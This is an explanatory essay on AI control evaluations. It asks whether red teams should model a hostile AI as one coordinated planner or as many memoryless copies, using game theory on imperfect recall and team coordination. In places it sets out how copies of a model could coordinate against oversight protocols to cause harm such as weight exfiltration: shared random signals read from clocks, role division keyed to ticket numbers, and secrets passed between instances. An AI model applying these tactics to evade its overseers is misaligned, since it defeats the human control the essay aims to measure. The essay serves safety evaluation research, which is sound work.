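# Whether AI control evaluations should assume one planner or many instances without shared memory

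## The question and the terms it needs

AI control is the part of AI safety research that studies how people can use an AI model safely even if it has its own goals and works against the people using it. Researchers assume the model has such goals, without first establishing whether it does, and ask whether the safeguards around it would hold. In their main test, the control evaluation, a team of people plays the hostile model and tries to defeat the safeguards, and the evaluators record how often the team fails.

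Companies usually run many copies of a model at once, and by default no copy can see another's work. Before a control evaluation begins, the evaluators therefore have to decide what kind of opponent the red team may play. The red team may be allowed to plan for all the copies together, as one mind would, or only to write a rule that each copy follows alone, with no memory of earlier runs and no information about the other copies. The same safeguards can look more or less safe depending on this choice, and the evaluators can't settle it by examining the safeguards alone.

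### What a control evaluation measures

Martin Soto's talk *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*, about work at the UK's AI Security Institute, starts with a model that can already cause some particular harm, such as copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the laboratory. Its developers cannot rule out that it would try, but they can raise the level of skill it would need, for example by having people or other AI systems check its work. The fixed set of such measures under test is called the protocol. Soto doubts that a company can learn from published research whether its protocol is good enough. The company's setting will differ in countless small ways from any published experiment, so it has to test its own protocol.

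In a control evaluation, a blue team first chooses the protocol and writes it down. A red team then prompts the model or trains it further so that it deliberately tries to get past that protocol. Finally, the evaluators run the altered model in a replica of the working environment, with a harmless event standing in for the harm, and count how often that event occurs. According to IEEE Spectrum, red teaming began in US government and military circles in the 1960s as a way to anticipate Soviet threats, and most people now know it from computer security. In a control evaluation, the red team stands in for the model rather than for human intruders, as it does in computer security. Most other safety tests have no such role. *Control Evaluations*, a chapter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, points out that they allow for a system that makes mistakes or pursues the wrong goal, but not for one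 that actively tries to get round the safeguards.

The test yields a safety score: the estimated probability that the adversary fails, under the worst strategy the red team finds. A strategy here is a rule for the whole period of use, with all its thousands of runs, and not for one run. If S is the set of strategies open to the red team and s is one of them, then

safety score = the minimum, over all s in S, of (1 − the probability of the harm when the adversary follows s).

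Evaluators take the minimum because an average would require them to know how likely a hostile model is to choose each strategy, and a competent adversary would choose whichever works best. If a hypothetical protocol stops strategy A 99 per cent of the time, strategy B 97 per cent and strategy C 90 per cent, its safety score is 90 per cent, although the average is a little over 95 per cent.

Now suppose that strategy C works only if each copy of the model knows what the other copies have done. If the real copies cannot know this, they cannot use C, and the score should be 97. The protocol has not changed, but S is smaller. Adding strategies to S can lower the score but never raise it. A safety score is therefore too high if the red team overlooks a strategy that a real model would find, and too low if the rules of the test allow a strategy that no real model could carry out.

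Soto lists the choice of permitted strategies among the technical questions that are still open. For example, if developers are confident that their model lacks some ability, even after allowing for the possibility that it hides what it can do, they probably should not let the red team train that ability into it, because the red team would then be too strong. Whether the copies may plan together is a similar question about memory and communication. Soto suggests that an impartial "green team" decide such questions in consultation with outside experts. So far, evaluators have commonly given the red team generous planning powers as a deliberately conservative choice. *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, by Redwood Research, which works on such tests, includes a strategy coordinated across all copies among these powers.

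### One model, many instances

An instance is one running copy of a model. Training produces a fixed file of weights. To run the model, a company loads that file onto a machine and gives the model text to work on. The company can load the same file onto as many machines as it can pay for. Each instance has its own context, meaning the instructions, documents and conversation it has received during that run. The context is the instance's only working memory, since answering a user does not ordinarily change the weights. When the run ends, the context is lost, and the next run starts from the same weights without it.

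A stateless instance keeps no memory of earlier runs and cannot see what other instances do. Whether instances are stateless depends on how a company sets the model up, and the company can change this without changing the weights. Instances are no longer stateless if they have a notebook that persists between sessions or a folder that many instances read and write.

The difference is easier to picture in a permit office where each clerk works alone in a closed room. The clerks are so alike in training and temperament that any two would approach the same application in the same way. Each clerk receives an application through a slot, decides it, passes it out, and then forgets it entirely. An inspector wants to know how likely the office's checks would be to stop a corrupt permit if the clerks were corrupt. She hires somebody to play the corrupt side and has to tell that person the rules.

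She could adopt the **single-planner assumption**, under which the red team may choose one joint plan for all instances. The office then has, in effect, one clerk who handles every form and remembers every case. This clerk can decide to pass exactly one corrupt permit in the year and be honest after that.

Under the much stricter **stateless assumption**, each instance must decide without memory or messages from the others. The red team gives every clerk the same sheet of instructions. The instructions can depend on the form or on a die roll, but adding "unless somebody has already done this" would be useless, because no clerk could tell. If the forms look alike, the red team cannot plan for exactly one corrupt permit. The closest it can get is a small chance of corruption on each form, which leaves the number of corrupt permits at the end of the year to luck.

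An **intermediate assumption** between these is that the copies have a shared random signal but no memory. A shared random signal is a random outcome that all members of a team can observe and act on without exchanging messages. In the clerk example, it could be a radio in every room that reads out the same random number each morning. The clerks still remember nothing and send nothing, but the sheet can now tie an action to the number, so that every clerk acts on mornings when a chosen number is read out and nobody acts on other mornings.

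All three assumptions treat every instance as equally malicious, but they differ in what the instances can know about one another. Copies can ignore a shared signal, and a planner that remembers every case can act as though it did not. Copies with a signal can therefore do anything stateless copies can, and a single planner can do anything either group can. For a given protocol, the safety score under a single planner cannot be higher than the score with a shared signal, which cannot be higher than the score for stateless copies. The definitions do not determine how large the gaps are, and some protocols may have no gap.

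### Copies of one program as one forgetful player

Game theorists described this kind of office long before language models existed. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, report John Isbell's 1957 interpretation of the "player" in a game as an organisation whose many agents share the same interests and act on different occasions. The organisation gives its agents instructions in advance, and together these instructions are its strategy. The organisation can be forgetful even if every member has an excellent memory, either because it has to keep the instructions simple or because its agents have trouble communicating.

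Software fits this reading rather well. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) argue that forgetful players are worth studying in AI, even though computers have plenty of reliable memory, partly because users may start the same source code many times in different contexts. They write that it can be useful to "consider this family of instantiations as a single agent", though its parts do not all have the same information. They make the same point about a system spread over many machines, which may act at one machine without information it had at another. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that this kind of forgetting follows known rules, which makes it easier to model than human forgetting. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, use the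 term "meta-player" for a single player that represents a whole team whose members cannot easily communicate.

A single player who forgets everything between moves is exactly as limited as a group of players who cannot communicate, so describing many instances as one player does not concede the single-planner assumption. The mathematics is the same whether we count one player or five hundred. It depends on which situations the player can tell apart and when it randomizes, and game theory has a term for each.

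An *information set* is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart, so it has to follow the same rule in all of them. If the first form of the year and the five-hundredth look the same, they belong to one information set for a clerk with no memory, and the clerk cannot follow different instructions for them. A clerk who remembers every case has a separate information set for each.

Piccione and Rubinstein define *perfect recall* in terms of a player's experience, which is the ordered list of the information sets it has passed through and the actions it took at each. A player has perfect recall if any two situations in the same information set have the same experience behind them, so that the player can work out its past from its current information set. In the plainer terms of *Conditional Recall* (2025), such players never forget what they did or what they knew. A player with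 *imperfect recall* does forget one or the other, which differs from never having had the information. A clerk who cannot see the inspector's desk is merely ignorant of what is on it, but a clerk who cannot remember whether she passed a corrupt permit yesterday has imperfect recall.

The clerks in the office have an extreme form of imperfect recall called *absentmindedness*, in which a player cannot tell whether it has already been in the same situation. Suppose instead that each clerk handled just one form, in order, and had a number on the door. The clerk in room 7 would know that six others had gone before but not what they did, so the office would be forgetful without being absentminded. Without the numbers, it would be absentminded again, because no clerk could tell whether the office had already faced this decision. The distinction matters when applying research on teams to copies of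 a model. In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat a team and a single player with imperfect recall as equivalent, but they only consider games in which players always know how many moves have been made, which rules out absentmindedness. Such work applies directly to copies that know their place in the sequence, but applying it to copies that do not requires more care.

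A *pure strategy* fixes one action for each information set. A *mixed strategy* is one pure strategy chosen by a single random draw at the start, as if head office wrote several instruction sheets, picked one by lot on opening day, and sent copies of it to every room. A *behavioural strategy* uses a separate random draw at each decision, as if every room had the same sheet, which told the clerk to roll a die each time a form came in. Piccione and Rubinstein stipulate that an absentminded player's rolls are independent, so a clerk who meets the same situation twice rolls again the second time.

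These terms can describe all three assumptions. The single planner is a player with perfect recall. Stateless instances correspond to a player with imperfect recall that is limited to behavioural strategies. The simplest shared random signal corresponds to a player with imperfect recall that can also use mixed strategies, so that a single random draw governs every room. The radio allows somewhat more, because a new number each morning lets today's clerks act differently from yesterday's.

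Researchers disagree on whether a forgetful player should be allowed mixed strategies. Carminati and colleagues allow them, with bridge partners or colluding poker players in mind, who can agree on a plan before the cards are dealt. Tewolde and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, exclude them. An agent following a mixed strategy has to coordinate its actions across information sets, for example through a correlating device, and they regard this as a form of memory, which their players are supposed to lack. Copies of a language model fall between the two cases. They do not meet before the game, but they share the same training and weights, so they at least start with the same policy.

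## Theory: what a player loses when it cannot remember

For many kinds of game, game theorists can calculate how much a player gains by remembering. The gain is zero in some games, and in others it doubles with every extra decision. An evaluator who knows which kind of game a task resembles can tell whether the choice between assuming a single planner and assuming stateless instances will matter.

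### One draw at the start, or one at each decision

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can get the same results by randomising once at the start (a mixed strategy) or afresh at each decision (a behavioural strategy). For every strategy of either kind, there is one of the other kind that reaches each possible ending of the game with the same probability. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) uses a small game to show why this depends on memory. A player picks a or b, and later picks c or d. Suppose it wants to play a and then c half of the time, and b and then d the other half. With a mixed strategy, it tosses one coin at the start to choose between the two plans. With perfect recall, it can get the same result from a behavioural strategy by tossing a coin for its first choice, then remembering that choice and picking the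 letter that goes with it.

If a player that can't remember its first choice picks a with probability p and later picks c with probability q, the unwanted pairs come up with probabilities p(1 − q) and (1 − p)q. Both probabilities are zero only if p and q are both 0 or both 1. The player can therefore avoid the unwanted pairs by always choosing the same wanted pair, but not by switching unpredictably between the two.

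Forgetting hurts a player when an opponent is trying to guess her choice. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) imagine a penalty taker who chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match. If she always shoots left, the goalkeeper dives left. If she tosses a coin for each choice, her choices differ on half of her kicks. The game has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies, meaning that whichever ones the two players use, at least one player would gain by changing. It does have an equilibrium if a single coin toss can settle both of her choices.

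In a control evaluation, the blue team has already fixed the protocol, so nobody is guessing. A mixed strategy then earns the weighted average of the plans it draws from, and no average can beat the best of those plans. One draw at the start therefore gives the red team nothing that it couldn't get by sending the best single sheet of instructions to every room. (Overseers who adapt, and signals that change from day to day, can make a shared draw more valuable.)

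### The absentminded driver

When a player is absentminded, Kuhn's equivalence fails in the other direction, because a behavioural strategy can beat every mixed one. In the standard example, from Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 paper, a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway to get home. He knows before he sets out that the exits look the same and that, on reaching one, he won't remember whether he has already passed another. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1.

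With a working memory he would pass one exit, take the next and get 4. Without it, both exits belong to one information set, so he needs one rule for both. "Exit" gives him 0 and "continue" gives him 1, and drawing lots between these rules before he leaves can't give him more than 1. He does better by randomising at each exit. If he continues with probability c each time,

expected payoff = (1 − c) × 0 + c(1 − c) × 4 + c² × 1 = 4c − 3c².

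The driver's expected payoff is highest at c = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. He then gets home on only two trips in nine, ends up in the motel on four, and ends up in the dangerous area on three.

To get home, the driver must take different actions in two situations that look identical, which no fixed rule allows. Randomising can produce both actions, but the driver cannot control their order. A lone player with perfect recall never needs to randomise, as Tewolde and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper. They describe a case where randomising helps, in which a company runs a recommendation system on many phones. The phones must act for a day without contacting the company or one another. Under a fixed rule, they would all show the same content and the company would learn very little about what people like, so it has each phone choose at random.

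For the same reason, identical copies of a model can't reliably divide roles. Suppose a harmful project has two parts, A and B, and two instances with exactly the same context must each do one. The instruction "you do A and the other copy does B" is useless, because both would do A. The best they can do is toss a coin each, which covers both parts half of the time. A single planner would cover every part every time, but when k copies choose independently among k parts, the chance that they cover them all is at most k! ÷ kᵏ. That is 22 per cent for three copies, just under 4 per cent for five and about 0.04 per cent for ten.

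The calculation assumes identical contexts, and even a small difference invalidates it. If each instance can see a ticket number, the red team can write "do A on odd tickets and B on even ones", and of two copies with consecutive tickets, one will do A and the other B without communicating. An evaluator who adopts the stateless assumption therefore has to list everything that could distinguish one run from another, including timestamps, user names and file paths.

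### How much the memory is worth

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) gives a general measure of losses like the driver's. It defines the value of recall as the best payoff a player can expect with perfect recall divided by the best it can expect without it. For the driver, this is 4 ÷ (4/3), or 3.

In the comparison, the player regains only what it once knew. In one of their examples, a forgetful player can expect 2/3. With perfect recall it can expect 3/2, and if it could also see a random event that was always hidden from it, it would get 2. Only the rise to 3/2 counts towards the value of recall. Similarly, a red team acting as a single planner may pool what all the instances saw, but if no instance ever saw which outputs the auditors checked, the red team shouldn't see it either. However, whether a fact counts as forgotten or hidden depends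 on how one describes the game. Berker and colleagues show that any hidden fact can become a forgotten one if we add a moment when the player sees it but has nothing to decide. An evaluator therefore has to use the actual set-up to determine what each instance observed.

If the harm counts as 1 and every other ending as 0, the expected payoff is the probability of harm, so the measure can be applied to safety scores. Suppose the red team succeeds 10 per cent of the time as a single planner, for a safety score of 90 per cent. The score for stateless instances is then 90 per cent if the value of recall is 1, 97.5 per cent if it is 4, and 99.99 per cent if it is 1,000.

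Berker and colleagues prove that the value of recall is exactly 1 in a single-player game with no chance moves and no absentmindedness. The player can write down in advance what to do in each situation, and because nothing random happens, it already knows what its earlier selves will have done, so it gains nothing from memory. Suppose ten instances handle ten different tasks, in an order that everyone knows, under a protocol with no random element. If the red team wants to hide one piece of a harmful program in each task, its instruction sheet can list which piece goes where. The evaluator then gets the same safety score whether it assumes one planner or many instances without shared memory.

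**Repeated situations.** To show how bad absentmindedness can be, Berker and colleagues describe a player called Lenny, who chooses left or right in each of n rounds, where n is even. He scores 1 if he chooses left throughout the first half and right throughout the second. Any mistake ends the game with a score of 0. He could always win if he remembered earlier rounds, but his memory resets after each one, so he has to choose left with the same probability p every time. His chance of winning is then pⁿᐟ² × (1 − p)ⁿᐟ², which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 2⁻ⁿ. He wins about one game in a thousand with ten rounds and about one in a million with twenty. With two rounds, Lenny is in the position of a driver who cares only about getting home, and he wins a quarter of the time.

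This is the worst case because Lenny needs both actions equally often. For any other ending, a forgetful player can match its odds to the mix of actions required. If an ending requires nine harmless runs followed by one harmful run, the player can act harmfully with probability 1/10 each time, which produces that sequence with probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 3.9 per cent. Berker and colleagues call this probability the absentmindedness coefficient of the ending, written α. It equals 1 if the player has to do the same thing on every visit. In games without chance moves, the value of recall is at most 1 ÷ α, where α is the coefficient of the player's favourite ending. For the driver this limit is 4, but the actual value of recall is 3 because the motel is worth something to him.

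Chance moves can create a gap between players with and without memory, even when there is no absentmindedness. Berker and colleagues' second forgetful player, Dory, sees one of n equally likely outcomes and must copy it twice. The outcome is in front of her the first time, but she has forgotten it by the second and has to guess, so she wins with probability 1/n. With memory, she would always win. Similarly, one instance in a company might find a randomly generated password that another instance needs. A single planner could use the password, but without shared memory the second instance would have to guess it.

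In general, memory can multiply a player's payoff in such games by at most the branching factor β, the number of cases a planner may need an answer for. One random event with six outcomes has a branching factor of 6. If a coin toss comes first and a roll of a six-sided die follows only after heads, the factor is 7, because there are six cases after heads and one after tails. The limit holds because a player without memory can always plan for the most valuable case and ignore the others.

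Chance moves don't always create a gap, though. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) describe a team whose two members, Alice and Bob, each choose heads or tails after a roll of a three-sided die numbered 0, 1 and 2. They win if their choices match on an even roll or differ on an odd one. If neither sees the die, they can both choose heads and win with probability 2/3. If Alice learns whether the roll was a 2 and Bob learns nothing, their best chance is still 2/3. Letting Bob remember what Alice learned wouldn't help either, because a roll that isn't a 2 is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1. Random audits in a protocol likewise make memory valuable only if an instance observes something about them that a later instance could use.

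When a game has both repeated situations and chance moves, the two limits multiply, so the value of recall is at most the largest branching factor (β) divided by the smallest absentmindedness coefficient (α). A task that combined four of Lenny's rounds with a three-way secret would have a limit of 3 ÷ (1/16), or 48. An evaluator who has only run the single-planner test can use this limit to calculate how much better the stateless score could be. If the limit is close to 1, the choice of assumption matters little.

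The table applies these results to tasks in which the protocol stops nothing, so that any safety comes from the lack of memory.

| What the harm requires | Safety score, single planner | Safety score, stateless instances |
|---|---|---|
| The same act in ten identical runs | 0% | 0% |
| A different act in each of ten distinguishable tasks | 0% | 0% |
| One of ten equally likely secrets, seen by one instance and used by another | 0% | 90% |
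| Nine harmless runs, then one harmful run, all identical | 0% | 96.1% |
| One act in five identical runs, then another act in the next five | 0% | 99.9% |

The last two rows are severe because a single act out of place ruins the plan. Many real harms would allow more error. If several sequences lead to the harm, their probabilities add up, and if an early attempt doesn't set the adversary back, stateless instances can try every time.

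### When memory leaves everyone worse off

More memory never hurts a player who faces a fixed protocol, but it can hurt when another player responds to that memory. Berker and colleagues construct a game between Alice and an investment bot. Alice can keep a small sum of money, ε, or let the bot begin with a free trial. If the bot cheats during the trial, the game ends, the bot gets nothing and Alice gets 2ε in compensation. If it behaves, it then manages her money. It can behave again, which gives the bot 2 and Alice 1, or steal everything, which gives the bot 3 and Alice nothing.

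Suppose the bot can't remember whether the trial is over. It must then behave with the same probability p during the trial and after it. If Alice stays, the bot's expected payoff is 2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p². This is highest at p = 1, so the bot does best by always behaving. Alice therefore stays, and the bot gets 2 and she gets 1. If the bot had perfect recall, it would behave during the trial and cheat afterwards. Alice would foresee this and walk away, leaving the bot with 0 and herself with ε. Both are worse off when the bot remembers, and because ε can be arbitrarily small, Alice can lose almost all of her payoff of 1.

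The blue team in a control evaluation commits to its protocol first, so it isn't in Alice's position. A company deciding whether to give its instances a persistent notebook is much closer to that position. If the company expects a model with a notebook to behave well only until the checks end, it may give it less work. Both the company and a model that wanted the work would then have been better off without the notebook.

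### Finding the best forgetful plan

The best strategy for a forgetful player can be very hard to find. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) treat the search as maximizing a polynomial whose variables are the probabilities that the player assigns to its actions. The driver's 4c − 3c² is a simple case, with one variable and one peak. A game with many information sets has many variables, and its polynomial can have many peaks of different heights.

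Finding the best strategy for a forgetful player is NP-hard. A fast method that worked on every such game would also quickly solve many other problems that have resisted computer scientists for decades, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The problem is already hard for games with only three moves and a single information set, if the player can have many actions to choose from. It is also hard without absentmindedness. By contrast, a lone player with perfect recall can find its best strategy in time that grows moderately with the size of the game. Berker and colleagues show that computing the value of recall is NP-hard too, because it requires finding the forgetful player's best payoff.

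A red team that improves its plan one instruction at a time can get stuck. Čermák and colleagues give an example with three information sets in which the best plan is worth just under 2.5. Another plan is worth 2, and the player can improve on it only by changing its actions in two information sets at once. A red team that changed one action at a time would stop at 2 and report a safety score that was too high.

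Some cases are easier. If all the instances are identical and each only chooses whether to act, the red team has one probability to set, so it can plot the expected payoff against that probability and pick the maximum. The search is also manageable under what game theorists call A-loss recall, where the player may forget which actions it took but never anything it learned from chance events. Instances would roughly meet this condition if they could all read the same log of incoming tasks and knew their place in it, but couldn't see one another's work. Gimbert and colleagues prove that any single-player game without absentmindedness can be rewritten as one with A-loss recall, but the new game may be exponentially larger.

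In their 2026 paper, Tewolde and colleagues measured how well existing methods perform on 61 problems they built. The largest has about 23 million nodes, where a node is a point in the game at which somebody moves or the game ends. Some problems involve testing an agent in simulation, others resemble Battleship played by somebody who forgets every shot that missed, and the rest are random. They gave each method four hours on most problems and twelve on three of the largest.

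Gurobi, a commercial solver, guarantees the best strategy if it finishes, but it finished on only 27.9 per cent of the problems. It failed on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes and on the others with more than about 20,000. The faster methods start from a random strategy and adjust its probabilities until no small change improves it. RM+, a version of regret matching, reached such a point on 90.2 per cent of the problems. AMSGrad did so on 98.4 per cent, although the researchers let it use the best of 27 settings for each problem. On a simulation problem with about 34,000 nodes, Gurobi took an hour and 42 minutes, while regret matching found an equally good strategy in under three seconds.

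But a strategy that no small change improves may still be much worse than the best one. On a random problem with about 35,000 nodes, Gurobi found a strategy worth 1.00, though it ran out of time before proving that strategy optimal. The faster methods typically settled on strategies worth between 0.92 and 0.95. Tewolde and colleagues also construct problems on which all of these methods can do arbitrarily badly. In one, the payoff from acting with probability x is (xᵏ − ε)² ÷ ε. With ε = 0.1 and k = 20, about 89 per cent of random starting points lead to a strategy worth 0.1, although always acting is worth 8.1. The payoff falls as x rises from 0 to about 0.89 and increases only after that, so a search that starts below 0.89 and improves the payoff in small steps moves towards 0.

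Even 23 million nodes is small next to a real deployment. If each run involves a single yes-or-no choice and every history counts separately, 24 runs produce a larger game. Red teams working with language models don't search complete game trees. They write prompts, train the model and experiment, and they can't prove that they have found the best plan. A hostile model would face the same search, but it might be better at it than the red team. If the evaluators suspect that their red team has missed a good plan for instances without shared memory, they can use the single-planner score as a lower limit, as long as they trust the search behind it.

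## Theory: separate players with and without a shared random signal

A forgetful player gains nothing from a single random draw at the start if the protocol is fixed, but the draw can help if the overseers adapt to what the player usually does. Game theorists have mostly studied this problem with teams. In an adversarial team game, several players receive the same payoff, and a single opponent tries to minimize it. The team members can agree on tactics beforehand but can't communicate during play.

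If the members are instances of a model and the opponent is its overseers, this setup comes close to the stateless assumption. The main difference is that team members can each have their own strategy, whereas identical copies can't divide roles.

### Three kinds of team

Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller proposed the standard solution for these games in 1997. Each member decides how likely it is to take each action, and makes its random draws separately from the others. The team assumes that the opponent will learn these probabilities, though not the draws themselves, and will respond in the most damaging way. It then picks the probabilities that give it the highest payoff in that worst case:

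team-maxmin value = the maximum, over all separate strategies of the members, of (the minimum, over all replies by the opponent, of the team's expected payoff).

If the payoff is 1 when the harm occurs and 0 otherwise, this value is a probability of harm. Subtracting it from 1 gives the safety score against overseers who know the model's habits.

Von Stengel and Koller proved that the opponent always has a reply that turns these strategies into an equilibrium, which they called a *team-maxmin equilibrium*. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the proof to games with infinitely many possible actions and shows why no other equilibrium can be better for the team. In any equilibrium, the opponent plays its most damaging reply, so the team receives the worst-case payoff of whatever strategies it uses. The team-maxmin value is by definition the highest worst-case payoff available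 to the team.

Two variants of this equilibrium give the members more ways to coordinate. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) compares a team with no device to one with a *correlation device* and one with a *communication device*. A correlation device draws a joint plan before play and gives each member its part. Throughout the game, members report what they see to a communication device, which recommends each action based on all the reports so far. A team with no device matches the stateless assumption, a correlation device provides a shared random signal, and a communication device turns the team into a single planner.

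Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, pictures the correlation device as a set of envelopes, each containing a complete plan for the team. Just before the game, the members pick one envelope at random. They can do this without meeting if they can all see the same clock, because each can feed the time into the same random number generator and pick the same envelope.

A team can always ignore extra help, as with the three assumptions about instances. Celli and Gatti therefore find that the three sets of achievable outcomes are nested, so a team with more help can achieve every outcome that a team with less help can. An outcome here means a probability for each possible ending of the game.

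An evaluator could give the red team a shared signal without noticing. In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) represent games as networks in which arrows show what each decision depends on. If a player may coordinate its decisions through one initial random draw, they add a node for that draw, with an arrow to each of those decisions. A similar diagram of a control evaluation would show whether the instances have any shared signal to act on.

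### Two letters and one guess

Suppose two team members each choose A or B, and the opponent guesses a letter. The team wins only if both members chose the letter the opponent didn't guess. Farina analyses the same game with three coins instead of letters.

The first member chooses A with probability p, and the second independently chooses A with probability q. If the opponent guesses B, the team wins with probability pq. If the opponent guesses A, the team wins with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The opponent knows p and q, so it makes whichever guess gives the team the lower probability of winning. The product of the two probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q). Neither p(1 − p) nor q(1 − q) can exceed 1/4, so the product can't exceed 1/16, and the lower probability can't exceed 1/4. The members reach 1/4 if each tosses a fair coin. The opponent's safety score is then 75 per cent.

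With a shared coin, both members choose A on heads and B on tails. The opponent may know this rule, but it can't see the toss, so it guesses wrong half the time. The team therefore wins half the time, and the safety score is 50 per cent. No team without advance knowledge of the guess could do better against an opponent who guesses at random. The shared coin helps because two separate coins disagree on half of the attempts, and the team loses whenever its members choose differently.

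However, the shared coin has to stay hidden from the overseers. If they can read the same clock as the instances and know the rule that turns the time into a letter, they can guess correctly every time. The team would then do better with separate coins.

In this game, full communication helps the team no more than the shared coin does, because neither member learns anything useful to the other. Celli and Gatti show how communication can matter by adding a "spy", a teammate who sees the opponent's move but makes no move of its own. If a spy in the two-letter game can tell the others which letter the opponent guessed, the team always wins and the safety score falls to zero. If the spy can't communicate, the scores remain 75 and 50 per cent.

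The game also has equilibria that are much worse for the team. If both members always choose A and the opponent always guesses A, the team never wins, but neither member can do better by changing strategy alone. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) uses an equivalent game to show that a badly chosen equilibrium can be worth nothing to the team even when the best one is worth 1/4. A search that improves one member's strategy at a time can get stuck at such an equilibrium, and a red team that stopped there would report a safety score of 100 per cent for the two-letter game.

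### The price of uncorrelation

Basilico and colleagues measure the worth of a shared signal as the ratio of what a team can guarantee with the signal to what it can guarantee without it. They call this ratio the *price of uncorrelation*. It resembles the value of recall, which compares players with and without memory. In the two-letter game, the price of uncorrelation is (1/2) ÷ (1/4), or 2.

For games with payoffs between 0 and 1, they prove that the price can't exceed mⁿ⁻², where m is the number of actions each player can choose from and n is the number of players, including the opponent. Some games reach this bound, including the two-letter game, where m = 2 and n = 3, and any larger game in which the team wins only if all its members pick the same option as the opponent. In these games, the team wins with probability 1/m if it has a shared signal and 1/mⁿ⁻¹ if it doesn't. For ten members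 choosing between two options, the safety score is 50 per cent with the signal and 99.9 per cent without it. For three members choosing from ten options, the scores are 90 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

Losing the shared signal can't reduce the team's success rate by a larger factor, because the members can still choose independently in a way based on the best plan that used the signal. One member chooses each action as often as it did under that plan, and each of the others chooses evenly among the actions it used. If the plan produced a combination of actions with probability r, the first member now plays its part with probability at least r, and each of the other n − 2 members does so with probability at least 1/m. The combination therefore still comes up with probability at least r ÷ mⁿ⁻². If three instances with two options each succeed 20 per cent of the time with a shared signal, they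 can succeed at least 5 per cent of the time without one, so the safety score without the signal can't be above 95 per cent.

In this construction, the members follow different rules, which identical copies couldn't do. *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2019) reaches the same limit with a different construction, in which each member's new probabilities depend only on how often the joint plan gave it each action. If the plan gave each action to every member equally often, all members can use the same probabilities, so identical copies could follow them.

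Schulman and Vazirani also point out that a more obvious method, in which each member keeps its frequencies from the joint plan but drops the shared signal, comes with no guarantee. Suppose the joint plan has three members all choose A on one occasion in 100 and all choose B on the rest. If each separately chose A 1 per cent of the time, all three would choose A only once in a million occasions. If each chose A 13.6 per cent of the time instead, all three would choose A about once in 400 occasions and B on about 65 per cent of them. A red team that only removes the coordination from a coordinated plan may therefore report a safety score that is much too high. It needs to search again for the best plan without the shared signal.

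The price of uncorrelation is often far below its limit. Basilico and colleagues generated random games with two, three or four team members, 100 for each combination of team size and number of actions. The average price was close to 1, and for two members with many actions it settled at about 1.15. Celli and Gatti also found very small losses in random games with several moves. However, in one family of games from Basilico and colleagues' 2017 experiments, modelled on firms that compete on price, coordination seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew.

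For some harms, random games probably understate how much a team loses by lacking a shared random signal. If payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 1, most combinations of actions give the team some payoff, so a team that fails to coordinate still does fairly well. A harm that occurs only if several instances make matching choices is closer to the worst case.

Other harms don't need matching choices. Suppose we change the two-letter game so that the team wins if at least one member chose the letter that the opponent didn't guess. If one member always chooses A and the other always chooses B, they win every time without a signal, so the price is 1. Identical copies can't divide the letters this way, but with separate fair coins they would still win three-quarters of the time. A shared coin that made them choose the same letter would reduce that to half.

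### Who commits first

In the calculations above, the team commits to its probabilities and the opponent responds. If the opponent instead commits first, and announces that it will guess by tossing a fair coin, both members can choose A every time. They win whenever the opponent guesses B, which is half of the time, and they don't need a shared coin. Any other announcement would help them. If the opponent guessed A 60 per cent of the time, for example, they would both choose B and win 60 per cent of the time. The fair coin is therefore the opponent's best commitment, and it gives a safety score of 50 per cent.

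| What the team has in the two-letter game | Safety score if the team commits first | Safety score if the opponent commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random choices | 75% | 50% |
| A shared coin that the opponent can't see | 50% | 50% |
| Full communication | 50% | 50% |
| Full communication and a spy | 0% | 0% |

John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the order of commitment makes no difference when one player faces one opponent and each can randomise. Farina shows that this is still true for a team with a shared signal but not always for a team without one. Schulman and Vazirani call the difference between the two orders the *duality gap* and describe it as the benefit of committing last. In the two-letter game, the gap is 1/4.

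The gap arises because the two members can gain by switching strategies together even when neither can gain by switching alone. If all three players toss separate fair coins, the team wins a quarter of the time. If one member switches to always choosing A, the other still matches it only half of the time, so the team still wins a quarter. If both switch, the team wins half of the time. Iimura notes that the equilibrium rules out only gains from a change by one member. A team that commits first can't profit from the joint switch, because the opponent would respond by always guessing A. An opponent who has already committed to a fair coin can't respond this way, so the switch is safe.

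Schulman and Vazirani allow for teams on both sides. Overseers can also form a team, for instance when several auditors each choose at random what to check. The duality gap is then the sum of what each team loses by having to commit first without a shared random signal. With k players on each side, two actions per player and payoffs from −1 to 1, the gap can be as large as 2 × (1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ). That is 1 for two teams of two and about 1.996 for two teams of ten, out of a possible 2. A company can avoid its own share of the loss by drawing up the whole audit schedule at once and keeping it secret.

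In a control evaluation, the blue team normally commits first, so the right-hand column applies. Suppose an evaluator reported a safety score of 75 per cent for a protocol that works like the two-letter game, on the grounds that copies of a model can't share a coin. The correct score would be 50 per cent. Lack of memory can still protect a fixed protocol, but for reasons other than the lack of a shared coin.

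The 50 per cent figure assumes that the red team knows the protocol and can tell both members to choose the same letter. Two members who always choose A win half the time against an opponent who guesses each letter with equal probability, but never against one who always guesses A.

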